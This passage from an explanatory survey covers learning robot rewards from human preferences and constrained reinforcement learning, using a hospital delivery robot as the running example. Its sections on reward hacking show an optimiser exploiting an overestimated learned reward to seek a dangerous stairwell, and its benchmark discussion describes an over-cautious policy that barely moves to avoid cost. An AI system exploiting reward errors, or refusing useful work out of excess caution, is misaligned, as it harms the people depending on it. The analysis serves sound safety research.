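Programs instead choose pairs using rules that take less computation. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the choices. They drew many more candidate pairs than they needed and kept those for which the models' predictions differed most. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs for which the predicted probability of either choice was closest to one half.

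The two rules can pick different pairs. Suppose three reward models all give a probability of 0.5 that a nurse will prefer one clip. This pair is ideal for the second rule, but the clips may simply be equally good, in which case her answer will be random. If the models give 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 for another pair, the average is a less balanced 0.65, but at least one model must be badly wrong, and her answer will help to show which. Disagreement seems the better guide here, but Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

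### Learning the policy without a reward model

A program can also fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Some early methods in the survey by Wirth and colleagues asked people to compare whole policies using examples of what each one did, but they needed new comparisons for every pair of policies. The 2023 paper *Contrastive Preference Learning* introduced a method of the same name that can learn from recorded clips and makes a different assumption about what people are judging.

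Suppose in clip A the robot starts far from the ward and drives straight towards it, but the clip ends before it arrives. In clip B, the robot starts at the ward door, wanders in a circle and then hands over its delivery. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the totals are 0 and 1, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer B with probability 0.73. But a nurse judging how well the robot behaved would probably choose A.

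The alternative is to assume that people judge by *regret*, meaning how much worse the robot did than it could have done from where it was. The *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a)$ of an action is the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the expected return from acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Regret is zero in clip A and positive in clip B, where the circle delayed the delivery. Regret also accounts for clips that start in different states, which the sum of rewards does not.

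*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) writes negative regret as the discounted sum of these advantages over a clip. To turn this into a training method, *Contrastive Preference Learning* uses a version of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy then satisfies

$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=A^*(s,a),$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. The program can therefore replace the unknown advantage with the logarithm of the policy's own probability. Without discounting, the chance of preferring one clip becomes

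$$P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)=\frac{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha+\pi(\tau^-)^\alpha},\qquad \pi(\tau)=\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula for comparisons of whole trajectories.

Suppose the current policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other clip 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05. With α = 1, the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent. If the nurse prefers it, training makes its actions more likely and the other clip's actions less likely. Training requires no reward model or trial and error, so it resembles ordinary classification.

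This simplicity has drawbacks. A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has judged, so the robot can try something new and learn from its score. A policy fitted only to recorded clips has no such score to learn from. The regret assumption also requires the judge to know what the robot could have done instead. A nurse who does not know that a bed was blocking the short route will mark the robot down for a detour that was its best option. Wirth and colleagues raised the same difficulty about action preferences.

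Whether people judge by regret or by totals probably depends on the task and the instructions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* cites research in which regret described human choices better, but a nurse told to watch for rudeness may just count rude moments.

### Corrections on a real robot arm

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects preferences from human interventions. A person watches a real robot arm while it learns and takes over with a hand controller when it starts to do something wrong. Each takeover produces an action preference, which ranks the person's action above the one the policy proposed in that state. The person does not have to imagine the alternatives, but has to be present and able to operate the robot.

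Preferences are only part of the training signal. The robot also receives a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects that the task is complete, and it starts with a few successful demonstrations. An ordinary algorithm learns from the reward. A second update moves the policy's action $\tilde a$ towards the person's action $a_p$ and away from the rejected action $a_w$ by minimising

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert\tilde a-a_p\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a_w\rVert\big).$$

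Suppose the policy would have steered straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and the person steered to 10 degrees. The expression in brackets is 0 − 10 = −10 at 10 degrees and 10 − 20 = −10 at 20 degrees. The correction therefore gives the policy a direction but not an exact angle, so the task reward has to determine how far to steer.

The factor β(s), which the researchers call a gate, controls how strongly a correction counts. During training, the program pushes the gate towards zero in states where the robot acted without help. Where the person intervened, it pushes the gate towards

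$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and Q is the estimated future return from an action. As the policy catches up with the person, the difference shrinks and the correction counts for less. It never stops counting altogether. Leaving aside a bonus for randomness, Q lies between 0 and 1 in these tasks, so the target can only vary between 0.27 and 0.73.

Mo and colleagues compared their method with five others on three tasks. The arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball, and pick up and place a sandbag that changed shape in its grip. The table gives each method's success rate after training, with no human help.

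| How the method uses corrections | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies them, without the task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Learns action values from them, without the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Adds them to the experience used for reward learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Builds the comparisons into the estimated values | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| Learns from the reward while staying close to a copy of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
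| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by only two percentage points on the sandbag task, so their claim that it substantially outperformed every alternative on both harder tasks is fair only for the ball task. The corrections were not enough by themselves, since success on the bell task fell from 100 to 34 percent without the reinforcement learning update for the policy.

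The gate clearly helped, since it reached 100 percent on the bell and a constant β of 0.5 reached 76 percent. A simpler gate, trained towards 0.5 where the person intervened and towards zero elsewhere, also reached 100 percent. The more elaborate target only made the robot faster, at 2.4 seconds per press instead of 3.0. Much of the benefit on this task may therefore come from ignoring the learned corrections where the person didn't intervene.

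The most useful result for a hospital comes from one sandbag experiment in which the operator gave imprecise help, moving the arm to a safe region instead of putting it back on course. Success fell from 68 to 52 percent with OHP-RL, and from 66 to 30 percent with the method that stays close to a copy of the corrections. A nurse who grabs the controller will usually be trying to get the robot out of the way, so a method that treats her action as a rough direction suits her better than one that imitates it. Mo and colleagues add that learning gets harder as tasks get longer, and a hospital delivery takes far longer than pressing a bell.

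### When people disagree

All of these methods train one policy, as if there were one judge. Suppose 60 percent of the nurses want the robot to stop when it meets them and 40 percent want it to keep moving. The Bradley–Terry model scores stopping only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than moving. But if nothing else affects the score, a policy trained to maximise it will stop every time, and the minority will never get what they want.

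Researchers treat such differences in several ways. Rajaram and colleagues treat them mainly as mistakes. They cite a 25 percent rate of disagreement between labellers in earlier work, and propose a method that ignores which clip was compared with which. It puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, trains a network to tell the sets apart, and rewards the robot for behaving like the preferred set as a whole. A few wrong labels change such a set very little. On simulated tasks, performance remained stable with up to 20 percent of labels wrong, while the performance of some other methods fell by as much as 73 percent on particular datasets. The method loses information, though, because a mediocre clip counts as preferred if it was compared with a terrible one.

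Agnihotri models how competent each rater is, which helps when some raters understand the task better than others but could do harm when they differ in taste. For example, a physiotherapist who thinks about patients on crutches may disagree with most of the nurses and still be right about what her patients need.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, assume that people really want different things. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a small number of groups and trains one policy for each. A single policy for everyone could neglect minorities, and a separate policy for every user would be expensive to check. In the United States, for instance, medical exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can't easily approve thousands of individual versions.

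Users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. A shared network first learns from everyone's clips, without the labels, by predicting how each action will change the state. The program then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best fits their labels and refitting each model to the labels of its assigned users.

Suppose a nurse has labelled three clips. One group's reward model gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, she belongs to the first with probability 0.81, so the program assigns her to that group. Her labels then count fully towards its model and slightly towards the other group's. The slight weight keeps a group with very few members from fitting its model to only a handful of labels.

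Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 artificial users. Each user scored a clip by a weighted average of three qualities, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait, and called it good if the score was above 0.5. Users differed only in their weights, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips.

PREC sorted users into two groups only slightly better than the best simpler method, scoring 0.64 against 0.62 on a standard measure of how compact and separate the groups are. With five groups, it scored 0.54 against 0.27. The researchers also measured average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30 percent, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. With accurate labels, three or five groups gave the best results on all three measures for every robot. A single shared policy did worse, and so did a separate policy for each user, since 50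 or 100 labels are too few to train a reliable reward model for one person. The pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 percent of the labels.

For the four-legged robot, the worst-off group of users still had an average satisfaction of only 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's comparison of simpler variants also appears to contain an error, because it lists a geometric mean (0.421) higher than the ordinary mean of the same scores (0.413), which is impossible.

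Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Real nurses may differ in ways that three dimensions don't capture, and their wishes may change between a quiet night and a busy morning. Assigning each person to a policy makes most sense for a device that one person uses at a time, such as an exoskeleton. The hospital robot may meet a nurse and a patient from different groups in the same corridor, and it can follow only one policy at a time.

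## What do learned preferences guarantee?

If all the nurses agree about manners and choose between clips exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their comparisons reveal a great deal about the reward, and theorems limit how far the trained robot can fall short of the best policy. Even then, the comparisons don't show where the nurses would set the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so they cannot put the stairwell off limits.

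### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

If the nurses choose clip A over clip B 88 percent of the time, the clips' total rewards differ by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With enough repeated answers, the program can measure this difference for every pair. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what such answers determine about the reward itself, assuming unlimited data and a known amount of randomness in people's choices.

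When people compare stretches of behaviour of every possible length, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons of complete episodes do not determine the reward of any place the robot could not reach. If staff kept the stairwell door locked during the trials, for example, any reward for the stairs would fit the answers equally well.

When episodes are complete, the program can also add a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ assigns a number to every state and has the same value in all starting states. With γ close to 1, this could be a bonus of about 5 for entering a ward and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The added term is harmless because it never changes which policies are best.

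The program learns more from people who sometimes make mistakes than from perfect judges. If a judge always picks the better clip, the program can learn only the order of the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fits the hospital. The robot can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky one that turns out well half the time and loses 10 the other half. The risk is worth taking if the good outcome is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a perfect judge ranks the good outcome first, the safe route second and the bad outcome last, so the program cannot learn from her answers which route the robot should take.

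If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, her error rate reveals how much the good outcome is worth. She would wrongly prefer the safe route about once in 60,000 comparisons if the good outcome is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. The theorem is correct that the reward is determined, but no hospital could collect enough answers to tell these two values apart.

### A bound for finite data

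Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee for a fixed set of n recorded episodes, each H steps long. It limits the *regret* of the trained policy, meaning the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}\right),\qquad C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

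The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and $d_h^\mu(s,a)$ is the same probability for the policy μ that produced the recordings. The ratio C measures how well the data cover the best policy. If the best policy takes some action in 2 percent of episodes and μ took it in 0.01 percent, C is at least 200. If μ never took it, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

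Ren and Xie first prove the bound for episodes that each carry one numerical label, equal on average to the total reward. They then extend it to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with the same dependence on H, C and n apart from constants that depend on the preference model. The first theorem assumes that

- the recorded policy produced the episodes independently of one another,
- the reward of each step lies between 0 and 1,
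- the program's class of reward functions contains the true one, and
- its class of value functions is rich enough to represent the estimates that arise during training.

Reaching a regret of ε takes about H⁴C/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With C = 2, getting within 1 of the best return takes about 20,000 episodes for a 10-step task, and getting within 100 takes about 200 million for a shift of 1,000 steps. Ren and Xie also prove that with numerical labels no algorithm can improve on this growth in H in the worst case, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. The difficulty comes from having one label for a whole episode instead of one for each step.

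The earlier paper *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward to depend on the entire episode in any way. Its algorithm can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and the paper proves that some such coverage is necessary. Covering whole episodes can be much harder than covering single steps. If the policy that generated the data chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, it takes each action half the time but produces any particular sequence of 20 actions only about once in a million episodes.

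This difference matters when the robot achieves its goal only if every step succeeds. For such goals, Ren and Xie show that a program learning from whole-episode labels may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even when the data cover single steps well. "Never enter the stairwell" is such a goal, since one bad step makes the whole shift a failure. If a developer only labels each recorded shift as clean or not clean, the program could, in the worst case, need an impossibly large number of shifts to learn the rule.

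### Comparisons do not fix a level

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and an additional 5 for making a delivery, which ends the episode. A direct route of 10 steps has a return of −10 + 5 = −5, and circling for 1,000 steps without delivering has a return of −1,000. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the direct route has a return of 15 and circling has a return of 1,000, so the best policy is never to deliver.

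No comparison of two equally long clips can distinguish these rewards. For clips of L steps and an added constant c,

$$\big(R(\sigma^1)+cL\big)-\big(R(\sigma^2)+cL\big)=R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2),$$

so the predicted choices stay the same. The constant the program ends up with may depend on accidents such as the initial weights of its network.

Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose in their own experiments. Without a workaround, the standard method performed very badly in grid worlds where episodes could end early. If every episode has the same length, the constant does no harm, because it raises every return equally. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length. A hospital could also fix the episode length by scoring whole shifts instead of single deliveries.

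Skalse and colleagues consider comparisons between clips of every length. These would determine the constant, because they include comparisons with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. If people prefer a one-step clip to an empty one 27 percent of the time, that step's reward is about −1. But it is hard to know what a nurse would mean by preferring a clip to nothing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a more practical approach, in which adding certain pairs of segments that reduce the ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

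Recent work on language models finds the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) adds that the scale is not identifiable either. The claims differ because they treat the randomness in people's choices differently. If the developer knows how random the choices are, she can infer that a clip preferred 88 percent of the time has a reward 2 higher than the alternative. If she doesn't, the difference could also be 1, with the clips judged by someone twice as consistent.

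Comparing actions only within the same state leaves even more undetermined, since a different constant can be added to the rewards in each state without changing any comparison. Two remedies add information that comparisons alone do not contain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward becomes unique once the reward of a reference action is known. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses absolute judgements. For example, if an answer's quality follows a bell curve and people rate it above 0 in 84 percent of cases and above 1 in half, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

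Preference comparisons rank behaviours without showing which are acceptable, and this matters most when the developer wants to prohibit something. Suppose two nurses compare clips of a hospital robot passing a patient at distances of 1 m, 50 cm and 10 cm. One nurse thinks all three are fine, and the other thinks all three are unacceptable. Both prefer more distance, so they can give identical answers to every comparison. Those answers don't show whether the hospital should let the robot operate at all.

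### How a small error becomes a large loss

Even if the level doesn't matter, a reward model can be accurate on nearly all its data and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose the program has learned these scores:

| Place | Share of recorded steps | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Top of the stairs | 0.1% | −4 | 1 |

The average error on the recorded steps is only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. But a robot that maximises the learned reward will spend as much time as it can at the top of the stairs. If it can stay there the whole time, its true reward is −4 per step instead of 0.1, a regret of 4.1 per step.

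The learned reward was wrong only at the top of the stairs, where the recorded robot rarely went. It was too high there, so training sent the new robot to that spot. An underestimate would have done little damage, because a robot avoids places that look worse than they are. Optimisation therefore tends to lead robots to places where the reward is overestimated. A test on fresh data might not reveal the error, since 1,000 more steps from the same source have a 37 percent chance of including none at the top of the stairs.

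*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. In the example, the coverage ratio for a robot that stays by the stairs is 1,000, so moving from the recorded policy to the new one can multiply the average error by up to 1,000. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 0.0001. If the recorded robot had visited the stairs on only one step in a million, the error would have to be below 0.0000001. Fluri and colleagues also found similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common precaution with language models.

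*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al.) shows that if two rewards rank the set of all randomised policies differently, and neither treats every policy as equally good, then they put some pair of policies in opposite orders. So a reward model that ranks policies even slightly wrongly will favour the worse policy in some pair. The harm depends on whether training finds such a pair and how much worse the favoured policy is.

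One defence is pessimism. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function that explains the choices nearly as well as the best one, and evaluate each policy under whichever is least favourable to it. With so few clips of the stairs, scores of 1 and −4 might both remain plausible, in which case the program would assume −4 and avoid the stairs. The exact calculation is hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues also suggest a more practical version that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

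Another defence is to ask people about the behaviour the optimiser is likely to choose. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates promising policies in a learned model of the environment and asks people to compare the results. The bound then no longer includes the reward's coverage ratio, though it still depends on errors in the learned model. In the hospital, the nurses would see a simulated robot heading for the stairs before a real one tried it. A method that asks only about recorded clips still needs the recordings to cover the best policy, as in *OPRIDE*'s (2026) bound.

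### What do people judge?

All of these results assume that the program has a correct model of how people choose between two clips. The usual model is that people compare the clips' total rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip, measured by its regret (introduced in the previous section).

The original example is a car near a brick wall, but it also works with the braking robot. In clip A, the robot starts at a safe distance from the wall and drives towards it at full speed. The clip ends before the crash but after it has become unavoidable. In clip B, the robot starts too close to a trolley to avoid touching it. It swerves, scrapes the trolley and ends in a clear corridor.

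Let a scrape cost 1 and a crash cost 10, with no other rewards. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is the best return available at its start, minus the sum of the reward in the clip and the best return available at its end:

| Clip | Best return at start | Reward in clip | Best return at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 |
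| B: scrapes the trolley | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

People will prefer A with probability 0.73 if they judge by total reward, but will almost certainly prefer B if they judge by regret. Most people would probably prefer B.

Regret also solves the problem of the added constant. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes which actions are best, so under regret it also changes which clips people prefer. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices over all pairs of clips determine the set of best policies, whether or not the choices contain random errors. Choices based on total reward do not guarantee this in several common settings.

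Knox and colleagues taught volunteers what each outcome for a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid was worth in dollars, then asked them to compare clips of the van. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 people who understood the task. The regret model predicted these choices modestly better than the total-reward model, giving them a typical probability of 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for total reward and 50 percent for a coin toss. With large sets of choices, both models led to near-optimal policies, and regret helped mainly when data were scarce.

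The standard method often works even if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The program fits the optimal advantage of each action, then treats it as a reward. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and all other actions have negative advantages, so a robot that maximises the sum still acts optimally.

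This can fail when the fitted scores contain errors. Suppose the program gives each step towards the ward a score of 0.2 instead of 0, and each step back −0.1. A robot that adds up the scores earns 0.1 each time it steps forward and back, or 50 over 1,000 steps, whereas a direct 10-step delivery earns 2. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action in each state would go straight to the ward. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler rule for regret-based choices.

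The question is still open. *SP3O* proposes a model between total reward and regret, because judges may not know what the robot could have done instead but can learn from a clip and extrapolate to what might happen next. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to change how people judge, for example by training them or changing the question. When people had learned to judge by regret, the total-reward model still recovered good reward functions, possibly for the reason Knox and colleagues gave in 2023. A hospital could similarly tell its nurses whether to judge the outcome or the driving, which seems easier than guessing which they had in mind.

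### Why no state is off limits

A learned preference alone does not exclude any state, even if everyone who sees the stairwell clips rejects them. Suppose nurses compare 100 pairs in which one clip shows the robot at the top of the stairs, and they choose the other clip every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this record is 51 percent if the clips in each pair differ in total score by 5, and 99.5 percent if they differ by 10. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the larger difference, and an even larger one would fit slightly better.

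The best fit is an infinite difference in scores, which training never reaches. Training stops at a finite difference that depends partly on how long it runs and how strongly it discourages large numbers. As with a finite hand-written penalty, a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the low score of the stairwell. The developer could forbid all states whose learned score is below some cutoff, but she would need another source of information to choose it, because comparisons do not fix the level of the scores.

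A bound on regret doesn't rule out falls down the stairwell either, because it limits an average. In Ren and Xie's setting, a fall at the start of a 1,000-step shift reduces the return by at most 1,000, the highest possible return. A robot that falls at the start of one shift in ten and otherwise follows the best policy therefore has a regret of at most 100. Their bound requires about 200 million recorded shifts to guarantee that level of regret.

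## What does each method cost in performance, data and labour?

Ren and Xie's bound of 200 million shifts is a worst case, and robots in experiments learn from far less data. A limit on the stairwell means the hospital gets fewer deliveries, while learning from preferences takes up the nurses' time.

### The price of a tighter budget

Suppose the stairwell zone contains two shortcuts. The first gains 3 deliveries for each step in the zone, for up to 10 steps per shift. The second gains 1 delivery per step, for up to 20 more steps. A robot that uses neither makes 100 deliveries. Let V(d) be the highest expected number of deliveries the robot can make with a budget of d steps in the zone.

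| Budget d | Best deliveries V(d) | Deliveries lost if the budget falls by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 0 |
| 25 | 145 | 1 |
| 15 | 135 | 1 |
| 5 | 115 | 3 |

The last column is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, λ\*. When the duality gap is zero, no policy scores more than V(d) on the Lagrangian with this multiplier:

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\le V(d).$$

Applying this to the best policy for some other budget d′ gives

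$$V(d')\le V(d)+\lambda^*\,(d'-d).$$

At a budget of 25, λ\* is 1, so a budget of 24 allows at most 144 deliveries and a budget of 26 at most 146. In general, tightening the budget by one unit lowers the best achievable total by at least λ\*, and loosening it by one unit raises that total by at most λ\*. As the budget shrinks, λ\* rises because the robot gives up its least valuable visits first.

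If λ\* is 3, keeping the robot out of the zone for one more step means three fewer deliveries, and a manager can decide whether that is worth it. Lagrangian training produces an estimate of λ\* as a by-product. In the earlier example of a robot that kept swinging between 0 and 90 steps in the zone, the multiplier stayed around 1, the number of deliveries gained per step in the zone. Reducing the step size to 0.001 did not stop the swings, but it kept the multiplier within 0.07 of the correct value once training had settled.

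### Return lost to the rule and return lost to caution

Suppose the hospital sets the budget at 10. The best possible robot then makes 130 deliveries, 20 fewer than without a limit. If the trained robot makes only 112 and spends 4 steps in the zone, it loses another 18 deliveries by avoiding the zone more than the budget requires. A better algorithm could recover those 18, but recovering the other 20 would require a looser limit.

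Researchers can rarely measure this split because nobody knows V(d) for a complicated task, but comparing several methods on the same task gives some idea of it. If one method stays within the budget and gets more reward than another, the rule cannot explain all of the second method's loss.

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Their simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing an object, and incur costs for entering hazardous areas. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods that learn from recorded data, using 17 tasks from Safety Gym, nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive, and eight from a third simulator. Bai and Zhang's team scale the return so that the worst recorded episode scores 0 and the best scores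 1, and divide the cost by the budget, so a cost above 1 exceeds the budget. The table shows average results for six of the methods.

| Method | Safety Gym return | Safety Gym cost | MetaDrive return | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all recorded episodes | 0.55 | 3.40 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Copies only episodes within the budget | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag (adds a Lagrange multiplier) | 0.58 | 3.59 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
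| CPQ (uses cautious estimates of reward and cost) | 0.21 | 1.70 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| FISOR (aims for no violations at all) | 0.42 | 3.81 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| RCDT (Bai and colleagues' method) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The agent in the first row is the closest to an unconstrained one, but it only imitates the recordings. An agent trained to maximise reward without a limit might earn more, so these figures probably understate how much the rule reduces reward.

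Copying only the safe episodes lowers the Safety Gym return from 0.55 to 0.40. Most or all of that loss was avoidable, because RCDT reaches 0.59 and is also within the budget on average. Bai and colleagues explain that discarding the unsafe episodes also discards most of the information in the recordings about how to get a high return.

How much return a method loses by obeying the rule varies a great deal between tasks. In one Safety Gym task, a simple robot earns reward for following a circular route but must stay inside a boundary. The best return within the budget was 0.58. Every method with a return above 0.6 used more than three times its budget, and the highest return, 0.86, came from a method that used 5.5 times its budget. The task and the rule seem to conflict here. In another task, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah must stay below a speed limit. Obeying that limit reduces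 return only slightly, since RCDT earned 0.98 at 8 percent of the budget, while the highest return of any method was 1.05, at 18 times the budget.

CPQ's result on MetaDrive is the clearest case of over-caution. Its cost is only 6 percent of the budget, but its return is below that of the worst recorded episode. A policy can produce this result by hardly moving the car, which avoids most crashes. FISOR's low return is harder to judge because it aims for a stricter rule than the one in the test, which may explain part of the loss. On the four circle tasks in Safety Gym, FISOR's costs were between 10 and 18 times the limit, while its average cost on the other 13 tasks was about 0.65 times the limit.

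RCDT's averages also hide failures on individual tasks. It went over budget on five of the 34 tasks, including four in Safety Gym, although its average there was within budget, at 0.95. All ten methods went over budget on two tasks in which a car follows a circle. Each score also hides some violations because it is an average over three budgets, which were 20, 40 and 80 on Safety Gym. A robot with a cost of 25 under all three would score 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31, an average of 0.73, and would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest budget.

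Recent work on training with live experience also suggests that some of the loss in return is avoidable. Liu and colleagues reduced violations on Safety-Gymnasium while keeping returns competitive or better. They suspect that a policy that keeps crossing the limit spends too little time in the safe region to learn how to earn reward there. However, damping these swings across the limit can make a robot too cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier damping method had a limited effect on multiplier networks and often reduced task performance.

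### The extra data a constraint needs

A constrained agent has to learn about costs as well as rewards, and costs are often rare. The example robot spends 250 steps in the zone in one shift out of ten, so its cost has a standard deviation of 75. To estimate its average cost to within 5 steps with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 75}{5}\right)^2\approx 860\text{ shifts}.$$

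Getting within 1 step takes about 21,600 shifts. The policy also changes during training, so old shifts gradually become less informative.

With recorded data, the developer needs examples of the behaviour she wants, and safe episodes with high returns may be scarce. Bai and colleagues analyse a simpler relative of their method, in which the developer asks a trained model for a particular return and cost. Their theorem limits the gap between what she asks for and what she gets to a multiple of

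$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here H is the length of the episode, ε limits the chance that a step differs from its usual result, and α is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that have the requested return and cost. If that share falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the expression in brackets rises from 12 to 102, so the bound becomes more than eight times looser. For costs, the theorem only limits how far the result can fall below the request, which is the harmless direction. The published inequality therefore does not guarantee safety, though a similar argument may well limit how far costs can exceed the request.

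One model of this kind can work under several budgets. Bai and colleagues trained RCDT once for each dataset and tested it under all three budgets, whereas most of the other methods needed a separate model for each budget. Using one model would save work for a hospital that wants a tighter limit during visiting hours.

### How many comparisons preferences need

Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to train simulated robots that nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Many later studies use a *scripted judge*, a program that picks whichever of two clips has the higher true reward. Researchers can then run hundreds of tests without human judges, but they measure only the number of labels and no other part of the human work.

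In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing pairs of clips that are easy to tell apart. Their program keeps pairs in which a robot arm moves a lot, then selects those in which it moves in clearly different directions. It also gives the robot a bonus for going to places that are common in the labelled clips but that the robot has rarely visited.

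Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, with a scripted judge providing 250 labels on four of the tasks and 1,000 on the other two. After a million steps of experience, the stronger version of SENIOR succeeded in 97 percent of attempts on average, compared with 53 to 70 percent for five other methods. On a door-locking task, it came close to 100 percent with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Ni and colleagues give no results for an agent trained on the true reward, but such an agent could do only slightly better than 97 percent.

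In tests on a real robot arm, the policies opened a door in 85 percent of attempts, closed one in 100 percent, opened a box in 90 percent and closed it in 60 percent. All the training took place in simulation, so these results measure how well the skills transfer to a real arm and provide little evidence about learning from people. Each figure comes from 20 attempts with the best policy from several training runs. With so few attempts, a measured rate of 60 percent is consistent with a true rate of about 40 to 80 percent.

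A developer can also reduce the number of labels by starting from a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to a reward that the developer already has:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'(s,a,r_0(s,a)).$$

The first term, r₀, could be a simple formula, code written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The program fits only the correction, r′, to the comparisons. For the hospital robot, r₀ might reward progress towards the ward, and r′, fitted to the nurses' choices, would teach the robot to slow down near people.

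The researchers' standard schedule on the simulated arm used 5,000 labels from a scripted judge over 500,000 steps. When they cut this to 500 labels, or asked for labels only a quarter as often, the success rate of PEBBLE, the standard method, fell below 60 percent. When training started from a rough reward, either hand-written or from a language model, the success rate stayed at 85 percent or above. Agents trained only on the rough reward reached at most 60 percent on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. The combined method still reached 100 percent when they reversed the sign of the rough reward. Its correction takes the rough reward's value as an input, so it can learn that low values are good.

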